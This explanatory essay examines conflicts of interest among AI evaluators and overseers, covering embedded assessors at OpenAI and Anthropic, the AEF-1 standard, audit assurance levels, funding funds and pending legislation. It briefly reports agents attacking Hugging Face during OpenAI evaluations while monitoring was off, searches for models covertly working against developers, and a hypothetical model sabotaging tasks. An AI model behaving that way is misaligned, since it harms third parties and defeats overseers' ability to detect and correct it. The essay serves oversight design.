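Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on September 18. Accenture's staff will assess the alignment of Anthropic's newest models, test their safeguards and try to make the models misbehave. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

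Anthropic will pay for the work directly. In the same announcement, it said the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, but that neither source exists yet. Anthropic deserves credit for pointing out this weakness itself. Its explanation is reasonable but incomplete, since a company that can commit $1 billion could presumably help set up a pooled fund.

Accenture is too large to depend on this contract. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture in fees over five years, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of the firm's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. The people who run the evaluation may still feel dependent on the contract, since their careers could depend on one client, as the careers of Arthur Andersen's partners on the Enron account did.

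The other business between the two companies may be a bigger problem. Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so if its evaluators found a serious fault in Claude, they would be criticising a product their own firm uses heavily. Accenture's position differs from Andersen's because it also buys from the company it evaluates. But Accenture has told its clients and staff to rely on Claude, so it has its own reasons to hope that Claude is safe.

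On the day of the Accenture announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, published an open letter titled *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It has more than 100 signatories, including the well-known AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The Forum asks labs to use evaluators that have no "other significant commercial business" with them, a condition Accenture would struggle to meet. Labs could still pay evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the findings.

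### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on November 16: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed published terms. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, studying how well the company's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. The table compares these terms with the Forum's letter.

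| What the letter asks for | What Transluce has |
|---|---|
| The same access as highly privileged employees | A handful of models, selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| No payment that depends on the findings | No payment at all, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing |
| Full editorial control | Editorial control, but no publishing of results on models OpenAI uses only internally |
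| Time-limited redactions, only to protect critical interests such as security and privacy | OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information" |
| Direct contact with the lab's board or another oversight body | Can go to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which will get the full report |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | None announced |

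OpenAI must also approve the individual staff members. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible, but it would be better if someone else decided whether an evaluator had a conflict.

The ban on publishing results about internal models leaves a serious gap, because some of the most worrying behaviour is likely to appear before a model's release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working inside OpenAI's own evaluations. Transluce may not be able to tell the public if it finds something alarming in an internal model.

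The SSC will, however, receive an unredacted report from people who don't work for OpenAI, and this may be the most valuable term in the agreement. The committee's part-time members otherwise depend heavily on what OpenAI's managers send them. Transluce can also take a complaint to them directly, so the committee won't be able to claim it was uninformed if it fails to act.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models are covertly working against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Apollo's publication terms at length. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions weaken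 its case.

The rule on conversations is stricter. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Requiring confirmation is reasonable because an employee can be mistaken, but OpenAI can also refuse to confirm something true. Apollo could then disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it couldn't publish what the employee said.

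In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say the pilots fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. Employees with complaints about their managers are probably the most likely to be put off by this rule.

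OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's, so the critics are right about the promise. Mowshowitz agrees with them but still welcomes the pilots, because OpenAI chose credible groups without being forced to. METR, for instance, can set its own priorities while it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

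Goodfire, by contrast, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but a team that helps fix a model will later be in a poor position to judge it.

Publication rights are also of limited use if nobody acts on the report. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in real decisions. OpenAI's announced terms do not require it to delay a model because an assessor is worried.

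### AEF-1

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* page describes as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. Evaluators fill in the checklist to show readers the conditions they worked under. METR used AEF-1 for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The participating labs approved which non-public information METR could disclose in that report. Transluce will use AEF-1 for the OpenAI pilot.

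AEF-1 requires that the company under test "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The evaluator must also clearly report potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. More specific questions include whether a competitor owns shares in the evaluator and whether any of the evaluation's staff also work for the lab or its direct competitors.

The Forum's letter goes further on payment, access and publication, and cites AEF-1 as an example of the terms that labs and evaluators should standardise and eventually enforce. For now, an evaluator that answers the checklist badly mainly risks embarrassment. Evaluators also wrote the standard for themselves, since Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. They know better than anyone how a lab can obstruct them, but they may be less alert to their own conflicts of interest, which are the subject of most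 criticism of AEF-1.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

Bak-Coleman examined AEF-1 in December 2026, after people involved with the Forum pointed him to it in response to his earlier essay. He complains that its 19 pages ignore the large existing literature on conflicts of interest, while the policy that medical journal editors use fits on about one page. He also describes a hypothetical evaluator who has given his shares in a lab to his sister, is funded by a charity belonging to the lab's investor, wants to do more evaluations for the lab, and receives a job offer from it halfway through the evaluation. He says no specific question on the checklist would reveal any of this.

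The table sets his six objections against the wording he quotes.

| Objection | What AEF-1 asks | Does the objection hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Recent employment | Whether staff "simultaneously work" for the lab or a direct competitor | Yes, the question covers only current jobs |
| Job offers | The same question | Yes |
| Control by a competitor | Bars control by the lab under test; a competitor's shares need only disclosure | Partly, since readers would at least learn of the shares |
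| Family ties | Disclosure of relevant potential conflicts | Partly, since a sister's shares arguably count, but no question prompts anyone to mention them |
| Future access | No specific question | Yes, though a question would not solve the problem |
| Donors' stakes in labs | No specific question | Largely, since the evaluator would have to know about the stakes and think them relevant |

The Forum's best defence is AEF-1's general disclosure rule. A job offer from the lab is clearly a potential conflict of interest, so an evaluator who hid one would break AEF-1 even if the checklist didn't ask about it. But people fill in forms by answering the questions on them, and an evaluator who is already inclined to think a job offer is harmless won't look for a general rule. Bak-Coleman's objections are therefore stronger against the checklist than against the standard as a whole.

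**Recent jobs.** Medical and scientific journals set a period within which past employment is considered relevant. *PNAS*, for example, considers competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI among others. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his old job. Cunningham had announced the move publicly, but a reader of the report would have had to look it up. Adding a question about past employment to the checklist would fix this with almost no extra work.

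METR's November assessment of Anthropic is a better test of the disclosure checklist, because one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR accurately answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment and disclosed the job talks elsewhere. Bak-Coleman takes the case as proof of a loophole, but it is also evidence that a conscientious evaluator will disclose more than the checklist requires.

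Readers still have to decide what to make of the disclosure, though. Someone hoping to join Anthropic might want to please it, but it isn't obvious which finding would have pleased it most. Evidence that AI was doubling the company's pace would alarm people worried about safety but attract investors shortly before a share sale. The evaluator was also one member of a team. The simplest remedy would have been for that person to leave the project when the talks began. That may be hard for a small organisation partway through an 11-week assessment, especially if few others have the necessary skills.

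The Forum's letter says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators, with no exception for competitors of the lab being tested. This rule would close the gap that Bak-Coleman found in the case of Goodfire, the OpenAI assessor in which Anthropic invested.

The objections about family and donors both concern money the evaluator never handles. An evaluator can, within reason, ask its staff about their relatives' shares. It can't easily learn what every donor owns, especially when donations arrive through a pooled fund, but it could ask its largest donors and publish their answers, much as Transluce already reports how much of its income comes from labs' employees.

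**Future access.** A lab can punish an evaluator by not inviting it back, and it doesn't have to give a reason. The letter asks for protection from retaliation, but this kind of retaliation would be very hard to prove.

METR's experience is somewhat encouraging. In a review published in May 2026, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the company's reliance on a staff survey, partly because the sample was small. Anthropic nevertheless asked METR to review its next report and then gave it deeper access. OpenAI likewise chose METR as an assessor less than three months after the unflattering report on Hugging Face.

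METR may be a special case because it is the best-known evaluator in the field. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) also notes that METR accepts no payment for its work. Outsiders would notice if a lab dropped METR after a harsh report, but they might not notice if it dropped a small evaluator that depended on its fees.

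## What would make evaluators and overseers independent of the labs?

If someone other than the lab chose and paid the evaluator, the lab would find it much harder to punish the evaluator for a harsh report. Labs could easily afford this, and it requires no new science. But California, New York and the EU don't require it, and only one of the three main bills in Congress clearly would. Changing who picks and pays evaluators also wouldn't help with directors who profit from a launch, so overseers need separate reforms.

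### Reforms for evaluators

| Reform | Conflict it reduces | Main cost | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled or government funding | The evaluator needs the lab's fees | The evaluator comes to depend on the fund or the government | A nonprofit or a public agency |
| Assignment by a third party | The lab can pick a lenient evaluator | Some evaluators will suit the job badly | The fund or a regulator |
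| Accreditation | Depends on the conditions | New groups find it harder to start | A professional body or a regulator |
| An inspector of evaluators | The evaluator can expect to get away with a soft report | Scarce experts spend time checking other experts | A body like the one that inspects US financial auditors |
| Cooling-off periods | Testers hope for a job at the lab or are loyal to old colleagues there | Fewer people can do the work | Evaluators, labs or a regulator |
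| Repeat checks | Nobody else knows what the evaluator saw | Some tests happen twice | The inspector or a second evaluator |
| A right to publish | The lab controls the text | Secrets may leak | A contract or a law, with a neutral referee for redactions |

Accreditation alone does the least to make evaluators independent. It can show that an evaluator is competent, but a competent evaluator may still depend on one client. The accrediting body would have to make independence a condition of accreditation, and it could start from AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard.

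A right to publish is the hardest safeguard to design because a lab's trade secrets are often also evidence about safety. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the lab's board and executives, and sometimes to a regulator, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. If a lab refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors can. A lab that withholds an awkward record would then get a worse report, rather than the milder one it may get now.

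### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, combines most of these reforms. It calls for private auditors to check labs' safety claims using confidential information, and to examine the whole company instead of one model. An audit of a lab's best-known product can be correct and still miss a riskier version that only staff use. For example, testing ChatGPT would not have revealed that OpenAI's monitoring was off during the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack.

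The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how far they can rely on an audit.

| Level | Length and access | What the audit could still miss | Independence conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; the auditor queries several versions of one system and sees a few internal documents | Any intentional concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | Standard disclosure of conflicts |
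| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the workings of key systems, extensive documents, interviews across the company | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | Cooling-off periods, income from varied sources, disclosed contract terms |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to every model and authority to examine anything | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself | Payment from someone other than the lab; an oversight body reads unredacted reports and can inspect the audit |
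| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several separately selected teams with no shared dependencies, probably with government involvement |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could add that she had reproduced the lab's own tests and confirmed that the lab followed its release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become possible during 2027 if investment began soon.

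Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI looks closest to AAL-1. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, such as staff interviews and internal data, but METR didn't have continuing access to the company's systems.

The independence conditions get stricter as the auditor's access deepens, which makes sense if people will rely more on deeper audits. But an AAL-1 auditor already has to take much of what the lab says on trust, and a lenient one could do a lot of damage. Although full access to every model may be years away, someone other than the lab could start paying for AAL-1 audits now.

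The proposal would also create an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. Several of the paper's many authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably gain work if labs had to be audited more, but the inspections and cooling-off periods would also constrain these employers.

### A common fund

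*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the leading AI companies contribute to a common fund, which would choose and pay evaluators in place of the company being evaluated. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would set qualifications for evaluators and rotate those who had worked with one company for a set period. Evaluators would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

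If each company paid 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, those spending $19 billion to $100 billion would each contribute about $10 million to $50 million. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. At those prices, $10 million would pay for at least 16 AAL-1 audits or perhaps ten AAL-2 audits. Anthropic expects to invest at least $200 million a year in its arrangement with Accenture, which is four times the largest contribution in this example.

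The fund would make it much harder for a lab to drop a small evaluator quietly after a harsh report, because the lab would no longer decide whom to invite. But the evaluators would still depend indirectly on the labs' money. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, could start the fund. If contributions stayed voluntary, the labs could together threaten to stop paying.

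Koivula and Tlaie take Germany's TÜV inspection system as their model. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. This shows that an industry can set up good inspections without the state forcing it to. However, an exploding boiler destroys its owner's property and may kill his workers, while an unsafe AI model may mostly harm people outside the lab. Labs therefore have less reason than boiler owners to pay for strict inspectors, so compulsory contributions would be safer than voluntary ones.

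### What the law requires now

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. It doesn't define independence or require someone other than the developer to choose the evaluator. A lab could apparently comply by hiring a firm that earns most of its income from that lab. New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law and doesn't seem to add a test of independence.

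The EU Code of Practice is stricter and generally requires companies that sign it to use outside evaluators with no financial, operational or management dependence on them. Tarn, which gets 60% of its income from Pellworth, would probably fail this test, but a firm that got 10% might pass. The company still picks the evaluator, and the Code lets it go without one in some circumstances.

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that each company agreed to work with an "independent external auditor" and to have a board committee evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according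 to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The companies have until December 31 to hire their auditors (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each lab hires its own auditor, so the accord does little about the conflict of interest that caused trouble at Enron and in Gujarat.

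### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals as they stood in early December. None is law. The table also includes a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress, described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026).

| Proposal | Who would test | Who could block a model |
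|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private verification organisations | The federal government |
| MONITOR Act | Private verification organisations | The federal government, which would have to approve an advanced model before its release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the labs | The Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators, who would need no licence | A court, if the government showed an imminent catastrophic risk |

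The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in separating evaluators from labs, because its evaluators would work for the government. They would test models before labs used them internally and before release, so their tests could cover systems like those behind the Hugging Face attack. But most of the Act's measures would not start for 18 months.

The most detailed rules on private evaluators are in the July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised. The July bill had two kinds of outside reviewer. One was a third party that large developers would hire every year to audit whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, although the developer could pay for the audit. This would stop Anthropic from using an auditor it partly owned, but it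 wouldn't stop OpenAI from using the same auditor.

Licensed verification organisations would assess the largest developers. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent from the AI industry as a whole, disclose its funding sources, and audit its staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules within 180 days. Depending on how strictly those rules interpret "independence from the artificial intelligence industry", they might exclude an evaluator funded by lab employees' donations.

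An organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to control catastrophic risks well enough. It could defend itself by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This rule is clever because it makes reporting problems the safest course for an evaluator. However, evaluators might also write very long reports, listing every conceivable weakness to protect themselves.

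Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, praised the July bill for licensing competing verifiers and letting the government revoke their licences. Competition could improve testing methods. But if labs choose their verifiers, the verifiers may also compete to please them, as credit-rating agencies seem to have done with their clients. The threat of revocation deters this only if the regulator is willing to act on it. With four or five qualified organisations in the country, revoking one's licence might leave a lab with nobody to test its next model.

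The bill's safety standard is also vague. A developer's precautions would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks, so an evaluator might have to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of a deadly cyberattack. Honest evaluators could easily disagree, and one who wanted to please a client could find a respectable argument for calling the client's precautions adequate.

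Anthropic's draft would leave out even the licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill then before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would revise that wording. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the July FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on third-party auditing. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws.

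Another approach is to give labs a financial reason to want honest evaluators. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A lab that expects to pay for the damage has more reason to look for faults before release. Koivula and Tlaie add that insurers could charge labs less if they undergo credible evaluations, though they admit that AI risks are much harder to insure than car accidents.

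### One design, tested on Pellworth

Suppose a common fund pays Tarn and assigns it to Pellworth, and an inspector has a second team repeat one in five of Tarn's evaluations. As before, Tarn expects $12 million of future profit from testing Pellworth and would lose $40 million if someone caught it issuing a false pass. Pellworth can still complain about Tarn, so a bad report raises Tarn's chance of losing the work by 5 percentage points instead of 30. Tarn's expected loss from an honest bad report falls from $3.6 million to $600,000.

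A recheck deters Tarn only if the second team finds the problem. Suppose the model sabotages a task once in every 1,000 runs, and Tarn has seen this happen but passes it anyway. A second team with time for 500 runs has a 39% chance of seeing the sabotage too, so repeating one evaluation in five exposes about 8% of these false passes. A 5% chance that the truth comes out some other way brings the total to about 12%.

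| Arrangement | Expected cost of an honest report | Chance that someone catches a false pass | Expected cost of a false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pellworth chooses and pays Tarn | $3.6 million | 5% | $2 million |
| Fund, with rechecks of 500 runs | $0.6 million | 12% | $5 million |
| Fund, with rechecks of 3,000 runs | $0.6 million | 23% | $9.2 million |
| Fund, and the inspector reads Tarn's logs instead | $0.6 million | 24% | $9.6 million |

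Reading the logs works best in this example because they already contain evidence of the sabotage. It probably also takes fewer resources than repeating the tests, provided that Tarn can't edit the logs first.

Tarn now has a strong reason to be honest, but its lead tester may not. Suppose a job at Pellworth would be worth an extra $1 million to her, and a harsh report would cut her chance of getting it by 20 percentage points. Honesty then costs her an expected $200,000. If she is dishonest, she has a 12% chance of getting caught and losing $500,000 in future earnings, an expected loss of only about $60,000. A rule that made her wait two years before joining Pellworth might reduce the value of the job to $250,000 and the expected cost of honesty to $50,000, just low enough to make honesty the better financial choice.

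The design does not prevent honest failures. If Tarn has time for only 500 runs, it will probably miss the sabotage even if it is fully independent. Pellworth also still decides what Tarn can see, unless the fund or a law sets the terms of access.

The model also omits false alarms. Pellworth is worth $100 billion, so if a mistaken report delayed a launch and cut its value by 5%, its owners would lose $5 billion. Tarn would lose little and might get more work from a worried fund. The inspector should therefore recheck some alarming reports as well as reassuring ones.

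### People, secrets and governments

The most immediate obstacle is the shortage of qualified people. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but a fund that needed specialists in biological weapons might find only one suitable group. Cooling-off periods make the shortage worse, and so do recusals like Paul Christiano's from model evaluations at CAISI, the US government's testing centre. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire subcontractors with different skills, which would at least let small specialist groups take part.

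Wider access also increases the risk of leaks. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have already had research secrets stolen, and an auditor who visits several labs could carry ideas between them. Brundage and colleagues propose methods from company mergers, where a small "clean team" sees the confidential data and takes no part in decisions that could exploit it. Auditors could also work on the lab's premises or on monitored computers. Some software lets auditors test a model without seeing its secrets, but researchers have so far tried it only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

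Slower testing is a real drawback, although audits needn't delay every release. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so a lab might release another model before the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-changing things such as governance once or twice a year, examining releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitoring the fastest-changing systems automatically. The lab would then need a shorter check before each launch, which would be more likely to miss rare problems.

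Government testing would not need lab money. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that, with only about five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry from scratch. It also warns that a requirement to test models before release is effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up.

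A public tester can also have conflicts of interest. Its staff may hope to work at a lab later, and the labs will lobby whoever supervises them, as accounting firms did before Enron collapsed. The government also uses AI and wants the country's companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals, so it may prefer a quick release. It may also use its power to block models as leverage for an unrelated purpose, such as forcing a lab to drop its limits on surveillance.

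Anthropic's draft gives the best protection against that kind of abuse, because the government would have to persuade a court. But it would be the hardest to use quickly, and proving that a catastrophe is imminent may be impossible until very late. A compromise would let officials block a model for a few weeks and require a judge's approval for anything longer. Political interference would be easier to spot if the testers were separate from the official who makes the decision and as much of their evidence as possible were published.

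### Freeing the overseers

Even an excellent report is wasted if its recipients have reasons to ignore it. Pellworth's five shared directors could each give up one of their two seats, so that none of them would review their own decisions. The Foundation would lose inside knowledge, but observers at the company's meetings could replace much of it. Pellworth could make this change itself, or a state attorney general could demand it. California and Delaware have required OpenAI's Foundation to have two directors who don't sit on the company's board, and they could ask for a majority of such directors.

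Overseers also need their own lawyers and staff. A lawyer who answers to Pellworth's chief executive is badly placed to advise the Foundation to overrule him. Ten full-time employees at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, which is less than 0.003% of the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI. The Foundation should pay them from its own money so that the company can't cut their budget. They would know less about the models than the company's engineers, at least at first, so they would need the right to see documents and question company staff without managers' permission.

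Limits on outside stakes would deal with conflicts like the one Sam Altman had through the fusion company Helion. If OpenAI's board had capped executives' stakes in its suppliers at 1%, Altman would have gained one cent of every dollar that OpenAI overpaid Helion, instead of about 31 cents. A blind trust, in which a manager trades without telling the owner, wouldn't have helped much, because Altman would have known that it initially held mostly Helion shares. The main drawback of a cap is that shares in a private company are hard to sell at a good price. An executive who refused to sell could keep his stake if the lab bought its electricity elsewhere.

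The easiest reform would be to require labs to publish recusals. After signing a deal, a lab would state who had stepped aside, when, whether they left the room, and who made the decision instead. Waiting until the deal is signed would protect the negotiations. Such a disclosure would have shown at the time what Altman's "recusal" from the Reddit talks involved.

Recusal works well for individual deals, but not when most of a board has the same conflict. If all nine directors whom OpenAI's Foundation shares with the company recused themselves from a decision about it, only Zico Kolter and Christiano would be left to decide.

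The six companies in the White House accord aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027. Enron's audit committee was independent but still ineffective, so the new committees should also meet their auditors without managers present.
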